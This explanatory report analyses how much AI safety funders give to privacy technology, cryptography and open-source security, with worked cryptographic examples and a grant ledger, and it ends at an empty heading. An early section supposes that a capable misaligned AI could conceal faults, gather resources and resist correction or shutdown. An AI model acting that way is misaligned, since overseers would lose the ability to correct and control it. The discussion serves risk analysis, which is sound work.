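# Privacy tools, applied cryptography and open-source security as gaps in AI safety philanthropy

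## What are these tools, and who funds AI safety?

AI safety philanthropy is private giving that aims to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. A handful of donors supply most of the money. They have spent it mainly on research into making AI systems follow human intentions (alignment), tests of what the systems can do (evaluations), law and policy, and training people for this work. Much less has gone to certain technologies from cryptography and software engineering: methods of using data without exposing it, ways to prove a statement is true without revealing anything else, fixes for open-source software, and digital credentials that no central party can track from one use to the next. Supporters of a programme called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, think these technologies can protect against dangerous AI. If so, the largest funders have been overlooking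 something useful, but the money may instead be better spent where it is, and some of the technologies might even increase the danger.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The main routes are people misusing AI, misaligned AI acting against human intentions, and a small group using AI to seize power. A tool that helps against one of these can be useless or harmful against another, so they need to be considered separately.

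Misuse occurs when an AI system does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm. A small group might use a system to help design a pathogen, or to write software that shuts down a country's hospitals and power stations. Attacks on that scale have so far required experts, and few experts want to kill large numbers of people. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest AI safety funder, already expects advances in synthetic biology to increase the risk of new bioweapons. An AI system that could coach a beginner through the work would add to that risk. Armed forces could also misuse AI. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded Ethereum (a blockchain, or shared public ledger that no single party controls) and started d/acc, thinks they are the most likely to cause an AI disaster. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, pointed out that militaries take frightening risks and make mistakes, and that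 governments exempt them from safety rules by default.

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than programming in aims directly, so a system can learn an aim that earns high scores in training but later leads it to act in ways they did not intend. A weak system with the wrong aim is a nuisance, but a very capable one might conceal the fault, gather resources and resist correction, since nearly any aim is easier to reach with more resources and hard to reach once operators switch the system off.

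In his first d/acc essay, Buterin used an analogy to question how firmly people could keep control of a system much cleverer than they are. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and whether, given long enough to talk, they could get the child to sign a paper setting them free. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, found the argument plausible but too broad. He pointed out that chess programs are vastly better than any human player, yet show no sign of taking over the world championship. This example limits the argument but doesn't refute it, because a chess program has no aims beyond the board and no means of acting outside it, whereas companies now sell AI systems that plan and act on their users' behalf.

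A small group could use AI to seize power even if the AI does exactly what it is told. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and AI might end that dependence. In passages that Nielsen quotes, Buterin argues that if OpenAI can serve more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, similar technology could let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, hold down an entire country. An army of robots would also replace the soldiers who might refuse a dictator's orders. Humans would still rule under such a regime, so it would be a permanent loss of human control only in the sense that nearly all humans would have lost control for good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, has a "Freedom Track" in its 2026 grant round for work on avoiding concentrations of authority.

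Secrecy, for example, can reduce one of the three dangers while increasing another. Encrypted messages can protect the opponents of a would-be dictator, but they can hide a group planning a massacre just as well.

### The technologies

A privacy-enhancing technology is a method for using data or software while hiding some of it from the parties involved. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent, but someone normally has to decrypt the file before using it. Privacy-enhancing technologies protect data while people use it, and they differ mainly in whom the user still has to trust.

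Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to what a data collector learns or publishes. Suppose a health agency wants to know how many of 1,000 people take an illegal drug. Each person privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" doesn't prove that someone takes the drug, because about a quarter of non-users also say it. The agency can still estimate the total. If 350 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second flip, which leaves about 100 among the 500 or so people who answered truthfully, or 20 per cent. Formally, changing one person's record may multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the coin scheme, a drug user says "yes" with probability 3/4 and a non-user with probability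 1/4, a ratio of 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The United States Census Bureau used a more elaborate form of differential privacy for the results of the 2020 census.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. For example, three hospitals might want the total number of patients with a new infection while each keeps its own count private. A hospital with 12 patients splits that number into three random-looking pieces that add up to 12 modulo 100, say 55, 81 and 76. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which see only a random number. The other two do the same with their counts. Each hospital then announces the sum of the pieces it holds, and these sums add up to the total modulo 100. Multiplying hidden values takes further rounds of messages, which makes complicated calculations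 slow, and the protection fails if enough of the parties collude.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a single outside party do a whole calculation on data it cannot read. A hospital could send an encrypted scan to a cloud company, have the company's software analyse it, and receive an encrypted diagnosis that only the hospital can open. In a simple version, the hospital keeps a secret odd number, say 101. It encrypts a bit (a 0 or a 1) by adding a small even number, called the noise, and a large multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 505 = 512, and another is 1 + 4 + 707 = 712. To decrypt, the hospital divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). The company, which does not know the secret number, can multiply 512 by 712 to get 364,544. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, the correct product of the two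 bits. Addition works in the same way, and additions and multiplications of bits are enough to build any program. But the noise grows with each calculation. Here one multiplication took the remainders from 7 and 5 to 35, and further multiplications would soon push the noise past 101 and spoil the answer. Craig Gentry, an American computer scientist, showed in 2009 how to shrink the noise without decrypting. This takes a lot of computation, and computing on encrypted data can take thousands of times as long as computing on plain data.

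A secure enclave is much faster but requires more trust. It is a protected part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read or alter. To prove which code is running, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code when it starts and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. A remote user can compare this fingerprint with that of the published source code before sending any data. The messaging service Signal uses enclaves to find out which of a user's contacts have Signal accounts without letting its staff see the address book. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have several times extracted secrets from enclaves by exploiting hardware flaws.

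A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it can show that a bank balance exceeds some minimum without disclosing the balance. Engineers often use a compact kind called a ZK-SNARK, which one computer produces and any other can check quickly, without further communication between them.

Decentralized identity applies such proofs to everyday credentials, which people hold themselves and can present without a central party tracking each use. A government might sign a digital driving licence and send it to the holder's phone. A shop that sells alcohol can then check the signature against the government's published key without the government learning of the visit. (When a person logs in to a website through a Google account, by contrast, Google can record which site it was.) With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone can show only that the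 licence is genuine and its holder is over eighteen, without revealing the name or date of birth. The issuer still decides who gets a credential, so "decentralized" refers mainly to how the credential is used.

Open-source security means finding, fixing and preventing flaws in freely shared software that other systems depend on. In 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web used for encryption. The library didn't check the length of certain messages, so an attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was a long one, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which sometimes included passwords. The fix took a few lines of code. The most thorough form of prevention is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every possible input, not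 just the ones somebody tested, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the specification itself.

These tools often work together. Buterin imagines a city in 2042 where thousands of people pool readings from pocket virus detectors. Zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy limit what anyone can learn about a contributor, and a cautious contributor can have an AI assistant check formal proofs that the cryptography works as intended.

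### A zero-knowledge proof in small numbers

Some proofs reveal nothing beyond their conclusion. For example, in 1989 the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a way for a person to prove that she knows a secret number, and so is the rightful holder of an account, without revealing the number.

The calculation is done modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing each product by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Because the cycle has eleven steps, 2 is said to have order 11, and multiples of 11 can be dropped from exponents. The prover chooses the secret x = 7 and publishes y = 2^7 mod 23 = 13 as her public key. She identifies herself to a verifier through a four-step exchange.

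1. The prover picks a fresh random number, r = 4, keeps it private, and sends the commitment t = 2^4 = 16.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The prover answers with s = r + c·x = 4 + 3·7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The verifier computes 2^s = 2^3 = 8. He also computes t·y^c = 16·13^3. Since 13^3 leaves 12, and 16·12 = 192 leaves 8, the two results match and he accepts.

They match because 2^(r + cx) is the same as 2^r multiplied by (2^x)^c, so a prover who knows x always passes.

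An impostor might also pass by guessing the challenge and preparing a commitment to suit it, but with eleven possible challenges she would succeed only one time in eleven. She cannot prepare for two challenges at once. Suppose the verifier had sent c = 5 in reply to the same commitment. The right answer would have been 4 + 5·7 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. Anyone who has both answers can subtract and solve for the secret: x = (6 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 3/2. Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6 (because 2·6 = 12, which leaves 1), and 3·6 = 18 leaves 7. So anyone able to answer two challenges to one commitment can work out x. A prover must never use the same r twice, because anyone who saw her answers to two different challenges could work out x in the same way.

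Why does the single answer s = 3 not give x away? It mixes the secret with r, which the verifier does not know, and since r was random every answer from 0 to 10 was equally likely whatever the secret. There is a more striking argument. The verifier could have written out the whole exchange alone. He picks c = 3 and s = 3 first and then looks for the t that makes the check come out, which is 8 divided by 12. Modulo 23, dividing by 12 is the same as multiplying by 2, so t = 16. He has produced exactly the record above without any knowledge of x, and a record that anyone can fabricate from public information cannot teach him anything new about the secret. The live exchange convinces him only because he saw the prover commit to t before she knew c. (The argument assumes that he picks his challenges at random, without regard to t.)

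With numbers this small the secret is not safe, since anyone can list the powers and find 13 in seventh place. Real systems use primes of more than 600 digits, or a different kind of arithmetic on elliptic curves with secrets of about 77 digits. Nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover x at that size, though a large quantum computer could do it. Practical versions also usually do without the live verifier. The prover derives the challenge from a scrambled fingerprint of her own commitment, which she cannot control, so she can post the proof for anyone to check. Schnorr's method proves only that someone knows a secret number. ZK-SNARKs extend the idea to statements about whole computations, such as that a certain program, run on data the verifier never sees, gave a particular output.

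### The funders, and d/acc

An AI safety funder is a philanthropy that gives a large part of its money to reduce catastrophic AI risk. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began supporting AI safety in 2015 and compares causes by how much is at stake, how little others give and how far extra money would help.

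The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Outside evaluators, who change from round to round, judge the applications. The 2025 round had twelve evaluators, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, mostly small ones to individuals and new projects. Its parent organization, EA Funds, announced in August 2026 that the fund was closing and that a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time staff would take over much of its work. The old fund's outgoing managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF* that few others made grants in AI safety when it began, whereas several grantmakers now run large programmes.

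The Future of Life Institute, an established AI safety organization, campaigns for limits on advanced AI and also makes grants, which accounted for 49 per cent of its spending in 2024. Buterin gave it a large, unconditional donation in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. He is also the leading advocate of tools that AI safety organizations have seldom funded.

He introduced d/acc in "My techno-optimism", a November 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto with a similar title by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its aim is to speed up technologies that tilt the offence-defence balance (the resources needed for a successful attack compared with those needed to prevent it) towards defence, without giving more power to central authorities. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential",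 meaning that some technologies deserve speeding up more than others.

### Why markets undersupply shared software

Part of the case for philanthropy in this area is that open-source software is close to what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can easily shut out those who do not pay. Copying the software costs almost nothing, and the licence lets everyone use it, including firms that have never contributed code or money.

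Suppose 1,000 companies rely on the same free software library, and a hidden flaw in it will cost each of them $5,000 a year on average. An expert review to find the flaw costs $200,000. The review would save the companies $5 million a year in total, but no company gains by paying for it alone, since it would spend $200,000 to save $5,000 a year. Each does best if somebody else pays, a problem economists call free riding. The companies could split the bill at $200 each, but someone would have to organize them, and any that refused to pay would still benefit from the repaired library.

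Protocols, the shared rules by which programs exchange data, also need many users before they become useful. A digital credential is of little use until shops and websites accept it, and they have little reason to accept it until many people hold one. Early adopters therefore spend money and effort on a benefit that arrives later and goes mostly to others. Security is also hard for buyers to judge. They can tell whether a program is fast or pleasant to use, but seldom whether it is safe, so a careful producer struggles to charge more than a careless one.

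Donors and d/acc sympathizers agree on much of this. Buterin argues in his essay that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right technologies. Nielsen remarked that safety and security are often undersupplied public goods, but complained that Buterin had not said what change to markets would correct this. Coefficient Giving gives similar reasons for its own existence. It says the benefits of early research spread so widely that almost nobody can profit from paying for it, and even large countries capture only a small part of the gain. It adds that competition between AI companies rewards new capabilities immediately, while the risks fall on other people.

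This argument applies more to some tools than others. Chip makers can charge for secure enclaves. A company may pay for encrypted computation because a customer or a law requires it, and blockchain businesses have commercial reasons to improve zero-knowledge proofs. The undersupply is likely to be worst where the product is free to everyone and no single user depends on it enough to pay, as with maintaining old software libraries. Strictly, a funding gap is useful work that would be done if a funder paid for it and that nobody else will pay for.

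A real funding gap may still fall outside an AI safety funder's remit. Such a funder is looking for safety goods, meaning things whose wider supply lowers catastrophic AI risk, and a technology can be a neglected public good without being a safety good. For example, a better digital licence might spare millions of people needless tracking, and deserve public money for that reason, without changing the danger from AI.

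## How much have AI safety funders given to this work?

Since 2022 Coefficient Giving has given at least $17.6 million for privacy technology and cryptography. All but $615,000 went to one nonprofit, OpenMined. The money paid for work on AI systems, mostly on ways for outsiders to check them. No grant has turned up for a general-purpose privacy tool, such as software for computing on encrypted data.

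Most of these grants were made before November 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient. Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, funds most of them and also lists many on its own website, so the same money can easily be counted twice.

The ledger below is based on searches for OpenMined, zero-knowledge proofs and hardware guarantees on AI chips, plus other security grants found along the way. The searches did not cover open-source security or decentralized identity. They also did not cover the full grant lists of the Long-Term Future Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors) and Schmidt Sciences (the science foundation of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy), or more than one round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. "None found" means that a search found no grants, while "not searched" means that the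 funder may have given a lot or nothing.

### The OpenMined grants

OpenMined develops PySyft, free software that lets a researcher analyse data or an AI model without the holder handing it over. Open Philanthropy first supported OpenMined in April 2022 with $28,320, enough to pay one researcher for a few months. The money was for research on how privacy-enhancing technologies could fit into the technical infrastructure for AI safety.

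In September 2023 Open Philanthropy gave OpenMined $6,000,000, more than 200 times as much, for a narrower purpose. The grant was for developing software that lets outside researchers and auditors work with advanced AI systems while protecting privacy, security and the developer's intellectual property.

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used PySyft to rehearse a "double-blind" evaluation, in which the tester does not see the model and the developer does not see the test. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and part of a public biology data set. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the rehearsal produced useful feedback but did not reach its main goal, which was for two organizations to run such an evaluation inside secure enclaves. OpenMined now says it has done this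 with a company's private model.

Good Ventures lists the third grant as $10,943,400 over two years for using PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The grant apparently dates from June 2025, although the Good Ventures entry has no award date and shows only that it was made after September 2023.

The three grants total $16,971,720. Open Philanthropy began with a small exploratory project and paid much more once the work had a definite use in overseeing AI. This shows that at least one AI safety funder will pay for privacy technology, though one grantee's history can't establish a general policy. The work may also benefit people outside AI. PySyft is open-source, so a hospital or a statistics office can use any improvement that isn't specific to testing AI models.

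### Zero-knowledge proofs and smaller projects

The remaining $615,000 went to the University of Illinois in February 2025 for research led by computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* (2025), the money covers two years of work on zero-knowledge proofs for third-party evaluations. An AI company could use them to prove facts about its model to an evaluator without revealing the weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The grant came from a call for projects on responsible AI governance rather than a cryptography programme.

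The same funder has given more money to Kang's work on measuring what AI systems can do. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Illinois Foundation $800,000 for a project, led by Kang, to build benchmarks (standard tests) of how well AI agents hack. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* (2025) lists another $265,000, and a list of grants from Open Philanthropy includes $680,000 for his research on AI benchmarks. The total is $1,745,000, nearly three times what the proofs received. Kang led both kinds of work, so a difference in talent can't explain the difference in money. But benchmarks may cost more to build, and the amounts he requested aren't public.

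The Open Philanthropy list also gives a rough idea of cryptography's share of the funding. It has 25 grants, apparently from around early 2025, and only the one for zero-knowledge proofs mentions cryptography in its title. Open Philanthropy published amounts for 24 of the 25, which total $27.9 million, and the zero-knowledge proofs grant accounts for 2.2 per cent of that. The sample is small enough that a single grant the size of OpenMined's would have changed the percentage completely, and some broader projects may involve cryptography without mentioning it in their titles.

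The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, comes closer to the interests of d/acc. In its *Secure AI Grant*, it invited work on formal verification, decentralized cryptographic tools and automated attacks that expose weaknesses in AI systems. The programme awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year across four areas: security technologies, AI tools for research and forecasting, safe interaction among many AI agents, and neurotechnology. If the four areas shared the money equally, security technologies would get between $1.1 million and $1.4 million a year, though the actual division may be quite different. Foresight's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) puts typical grants at $10,000 to over $300,000, with no set maximum. By comparison, the last two OpenMined awards were $6 million and nearly $11 million.

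OpenMined is also a Foresight Institute grantee, but no amount is listed. Foresight's *Request for Proposals* on security technologies describes an earlier project that developed formal threat models for the use of cryptography in AI. A threat model specifies precisely what an attacker can see and do. The researchers used theirs to look for weaknesses in, for example, the hidden marks that identify a model.

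Theoretical work of this kind can be cheap. On Manifund, a website where applicants post projects for donors to choose from, a researcher sought about $8,000 a month for four to twelve months to design affordable zero-knowledge proofs about AI training. One example in the application, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, is that a developer could prove how much computation a training run used. A year of the work would cost about $96,000, less than 1 per cent of the last OpenMined grant.

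### Security of AI laboratories and chips

The largest effort on chips in the ledger is a grant round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund organized in the second half of 2024. It funded work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms that would let several parties, such as rival governments, confirm that the owner of an AI chip is keeping to an agreement without seeing everything else the chip does. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), Jaan Tallinn provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The total was slightly above the $1 million to $4 million the fund had expected to distribute.

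Tallinn's share went to three companies. Earendil, which had two projects on security layers and technical standards, received $1,342,000 from the round as a whole. Amodo Design received $1,229,000 and TamperSec $461,000. The Future of Life Institute's share went to universities and nonprofits, almost half of it to the University of Southern California. These were recommended amounts, and the fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons.

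Coefficient's grants for security are harder to add up. Six small grants, totaling $974,636, clearly deal with the security of AI systems or train people to work on it. The largest supports a University of Oxford project on protecting advanced AI from cyber theft, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant fMMStl4R8m*, an entry in an online database that copies funders' records. Three of the others paid for training, including a four-week course for twenty people that Longterm Wiki also describes.

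Two far larger grants may contain a lot of security work or very little. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists $8,324,325 for the AI Security and Stability Program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024) describes a gift of $6,000,000 to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who assigned it to the Technology and Security Policy Center. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) credits the two think tanks with work on enforcement mechanisms in chips and on how someone might steal model weights. But both also do a lot of ordinary policy research, so neither sum measures spending on security.

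Coefficient has spent much more on testing whether AI can break into computers than on the six small security grants. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University $2,937,000 and New York University $2,077,350, each for a benchmark of this ability. Good Ventures lists a further $3,390,000 for the University of California, Berkeley. With Kang's two grants for hacking benchmarks, the total is $9,469,350, almost ten times as much as the six small grants. These tests can show developers and governments that a system is dangerous, but they don't repair software. Adding up every grant with "cyber" in its title will therefore greatly overstate the spending on defence.

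The ledger leaves out those benchmarks and two other grants that may look relevant. One is $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for policy work, and Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative* (2025) describes it as research and workshops on enforcing export controls. Open Philanthropy also gave Wavefront Security $206,464 to offer nonprofits cheaper security services, but a service for selected charities isn't a public good in the way a repaired software library is.

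All the money in the table below came through Coefficient, under its present or former name, except the Foresight grant and the round on chip guarantees. The last column shows who published each record.

| Category | Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology and cryptography | OpenMined | April 2022 | $28,320 | Research on privacy technology and AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
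| | OpenMined | September 2023 | $6,000,000 | Software for outside audits of AI | Open Philanthropy |
| | OpenMined | Probably June 2025 | $10,943,400 | Model evaluations with secure enclaves | Good Ventures |
| | University of Illinois | February 2025 | $615,000 | Zero-knowledge proofs for AI evaluations | Good Ventures |
| | OpenMined | No date | No amount | Grant under the Secure AI programme | Foresight Institute |
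| Open-source security | Theorem; other grants not searched | By October 2025 | No amount | Formal verification of AI-written code | Coefficient Giving |
| Decentralized identity | Not searched | | | | |
| Security of AI laboratories and chips | Nine projects on chip guarantees | 2024 | $4.1 million | Feasibility research and development | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| | University of Oxford | November 2024 | $264,666 | Protecting AI systems from cyber theft | Longterm Wiki |
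| | Conjecture | June 2025 | $223,134 | Course in AI security | Good Ventures |
| | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | $154,801 | Governance research on hardware security features | Open Philanthropy |
| | Berryville Institute of Machine Learning | No date | $150,000 | Classifying attacks on machine learning | Longterm Wiki |
| | Effective Altruism Israel | No date | $139,228 | Pilot programme for information security talent | Open Philanthropy |
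| | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | No date | $42,807 | Cybersecurity course for students | Open Philanthropy |
| | Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | $8,324,325 | AI Security and Stability Program (security share unknown) | Good Ventures |
| | RAND | August 2024 | $6,000,000 | At its president's discretion (security share unknown) | Good Ventures |

### What the funders have asked for

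Calls for proposals show what funders want to support, including work that few people have yet offered to do. Several calls have mentioned cryptography, hardware or information security, nearly always in connection with AI.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered between $2 million and $10 million for research on ways to check how AI chips are used. For example, a chip might prove which country it is in without revealing its exact location, so that officials could enforce export controls. Longview suggested zero-knowledge proofs as a way to protect users' privacy and freedom, and gave strong priority to projects that would verify compliance locally or in a decentralized way.

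Part of the Longview call sought specialists to attack the existing protections on chips such as Nvidia's H100, including secure enclaves, and to look especially for hardware flaws that the maker can fix only in its next design. This work could also help users with no interest in AI policy, such as a bank that processes customers' records on the same chips. The ledger does not include Longview's awards under this call, which have not been searched for.

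Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has treated cryptography as part of AI governance. Its *Request for Proposals* covered six areas, including technical AI governance, meaning tools for monitoring AI and enforcing rules on it. An AI-written summary of the call put typical grants at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The call closed on 25 January 2026, and Coefficient then moved more of its staff from that call to finding important gaps themselves.

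Coefficient Giving has since started to recruit people to fill such gaps. Its *About Project Tailwind* appeals for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, and its *Build something important* offers them ideas that individual grantmakers want to fund. Coefficient Giving is particularly interested in applicants who have built complex hardware or security-critical systems.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* includes a grantmaker's request for software that would let a company develop and run a frontier model almost entirely inside a confidential computing environment, which normally means secure enclaves. The post also lists technologies for verifying international AI treaties, and router software that could detect and block attempts to take a model's weights out of a company.

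When a grantmaker has money but can't find a founder, the shortage is of people, and a larger budget alone would not fix it. Training can help, and another call, *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, accepts projects in information security as well as alignment, governance and economics. But the funders were looking for people to work on AI, so their founder appeals and training grants are not evidence of a shortage of people to maintain open-source libraries or build private credentials.

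Foresight Institute has kept cryptography in its programmes for longer. An early call covered computer security, cryptography and related techniques for securing AI systems. Foresight later announced that it was changing the focus of the Secure AI Grant and would support only a few exceptional projects in one third-quarter round. Its newer programme, described in *Secure AI*, still includes computer security, privacy and decentralized cooperation.

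Two other funders chose broader subjects. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) reports that Schmidt Sciences committed $10 million to 27 projects in the basic science of AI safety, or about $370,000 each on average. Kang leads one of them. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum runs, requested proposals on cybersecurity, biosecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The resulting awards totaled more than $5 million for 11 recipients, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* requested, among other things, tests of whether AI can discover and exploit new security flaws, and studies of how much it helps attackers and defenders. This work is close to the benchmark work that Coefficient already supports.

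### How this compares with total giving

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals exclude biosecurity funding, which has grown from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

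If the third OpenMined grant dates from June 2025, Coefficient's privacy and cryptography grants for that year total $11,558,400, or 3.3 per cent of its 2025 giving. The ledger has no such grant with a known amount for 2024, so the share for the two years together is 2.2 per cent. If Coefficient gives $1 billion in 2026, it would have to give about $33 million to this work to match the 2025 share. The ledger has no grants from 2026 at all, but this gap is not evidence that Coefficient has stopped funding the work.

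These percentages are approximate because the years and categories do not match exactly. Coefficient's description of the totals does not mention governance, but the Illinois grant came from a governance call, and Coefficient's governance and policy team recommended the RAND gift. If the totals exclude governance grants, neither should be counted in the percentages. The totals are also commitments, so a two-year grant can count entirely in the year Coefficient approves it, even though the recipient spends half of it later. The full $16,971,720 for OpenMined spans more than three years, so comparing all of it with one year's total would exaggerate its share.

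Comparing single grants avoids some of these difficulties. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, more than nine times the total it has given OpenMined. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, got a three-year renewal of $68 million, four times the OpenMined total. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million across AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, about 20 times its three OpenMined grants combined. August was an exceptional month, but it shows that Coefficient could easily afford to double or triple its support for cryptography if its staff found projects they liked.

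### How the gap changes with the counting rule

How much AI safety funders have neglected this work depends on how broadly it is defined. A narrow definition covers only general-purpose tools, which people would use whether or not they cared about AI. A broader one also covers the same techniques adapted for overseeing AI. Each row of the table below adds another kind of grant to those in the rows above.

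| What the count includes | Grants added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose privacy tools only | None with a known amount | None found |
| Privacy tools and cryptography for AI oversight | OpenMined and University of Illinois | $17.6 million |
| Guarantees built into AI chips | The 2024 round on chip guarantees | $21.7 million |
| Security of AI systems, and training for it | Six small grants | $22.7 million |
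| Think-tank programmes that include some security work | Center for a New American Security and RAND | $37.0 million |
| Tests of AI hacking ability | Five benchmark grants | $46.5 million |

The last two rows double the total but add little that a d/acc supporter would recognize as a defensive tool, since think tanks mostly produce research and advice, and benchmarks measure the threat. Based on the grants with known amounts, a fair estimate of funding for technology and the people who build it is therefore between $17.6 million and $22.7 million. Including the awards from Longview and Foresight could raise it a good deal.

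AI safety funders appear to have given almost nothing to general-purpose privacy tools, though a wider search might find exceptions. Separate searches are needed to tell whether the same is true of open-source security and decentralized identity. These general-purpose tools will matter most to donors who think society needs stronger defences everywhere. If a donor wants to reduce catastrophic AI risk as cheaply as possible, they may think only the funding for AI oversight matters, and on that view funders have neglected cryptography much less.

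The grant to Theorem is hard to classify under either rule. Coefficient supported Theorem, which began as a research nonprofit and is now a start-up, to develop formal verification that can keep up with the amount of code AI systems now write. The justification is about AI, but a method that proves a program correct need not depend on who wrote the program. Theorem's tools might one day check old encryption libraries as readily as AI-written code, and Coefficient would then have funded at least one general-purpose defence.

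## Who else pays for privacy, cryptography and open-source security?

Some of this work is already well funded from outside AI safety. Blockchain organizations pay for zero-knowledge proofs, and European governments pay for digital identity wallets. The shortage is clearest among maintainers of common software libraries, since a German public fund for them received requests for almost five times the amount it had provided. General-purpose privacy tools fall in between. Much of their known funding comes from donors whose wealth is in ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and one of the main donors cut its budget by about 40 per cent in 2026.

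### Buterin's 16,384 ETH

On 30 January 2026 Vitalik Buterin announced that he had withdrawn 16,384 ETH, then worth about $45 million, to spend on open-source technology over the coming years. According to MPost's *Vitalik Buterin Allocates 16,384 ETH* (2026), his aim is a complete set of open, secure and verifiable software and hardware, from chips and operating systems to messaging, finance and governance. The projects he named include Vensa, which develops open designs for security-critical chips, and ucritter, which combines zero-knowledge proofs, fully homomorphic encryption and differential privacy. The plan also includes biotechnology and air-quality monitoring, and he gave no breakdown, so the share for privacy and cryptography is unknown.

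Crypto Valley Journal's *Vitalik Buterin sells over 17,000 ETH for roughly $35 million* reports that he sold 17,196 ETH in February, slightly more than he had set aside. At the January price, the sales would have raised about $47 million instead of roughly $35 million. No public account of how he has used the money has turned up, so the amount spent so far is unknown. Spread evenly over five years, $35 million would come to $7 million a year.

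Some of this money also replaces spending by the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development. Buterin said he was taking on work that the Foundation might previously have run as special projects, so adding his commitment to the Foundation's old budget would count some work twice.

Buterin has made separate gifts to encrypted messaging apps and to Shielded Labs, which works on Zcash, a cryptocurrency that lets users hide who paid whom and how much. These gifts support private communication and payments, but they do little for a hospital that wants to analyse encrypted records.

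He has given far more to biosecurity. According to *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026), his funds Balvi and Kanro have distributed over $400 million for pandemic prevention, indoor air quality and open-source biosecurity. That is about nine times the January value of the ETH commitment. So even the founder of d/acc has put most of his known defensive giving into defenses in the physical world, though he may have felt less need to fund cryptography while the Ethereum Foundation was funding it.

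### The Ethereum Foundation's privacy work

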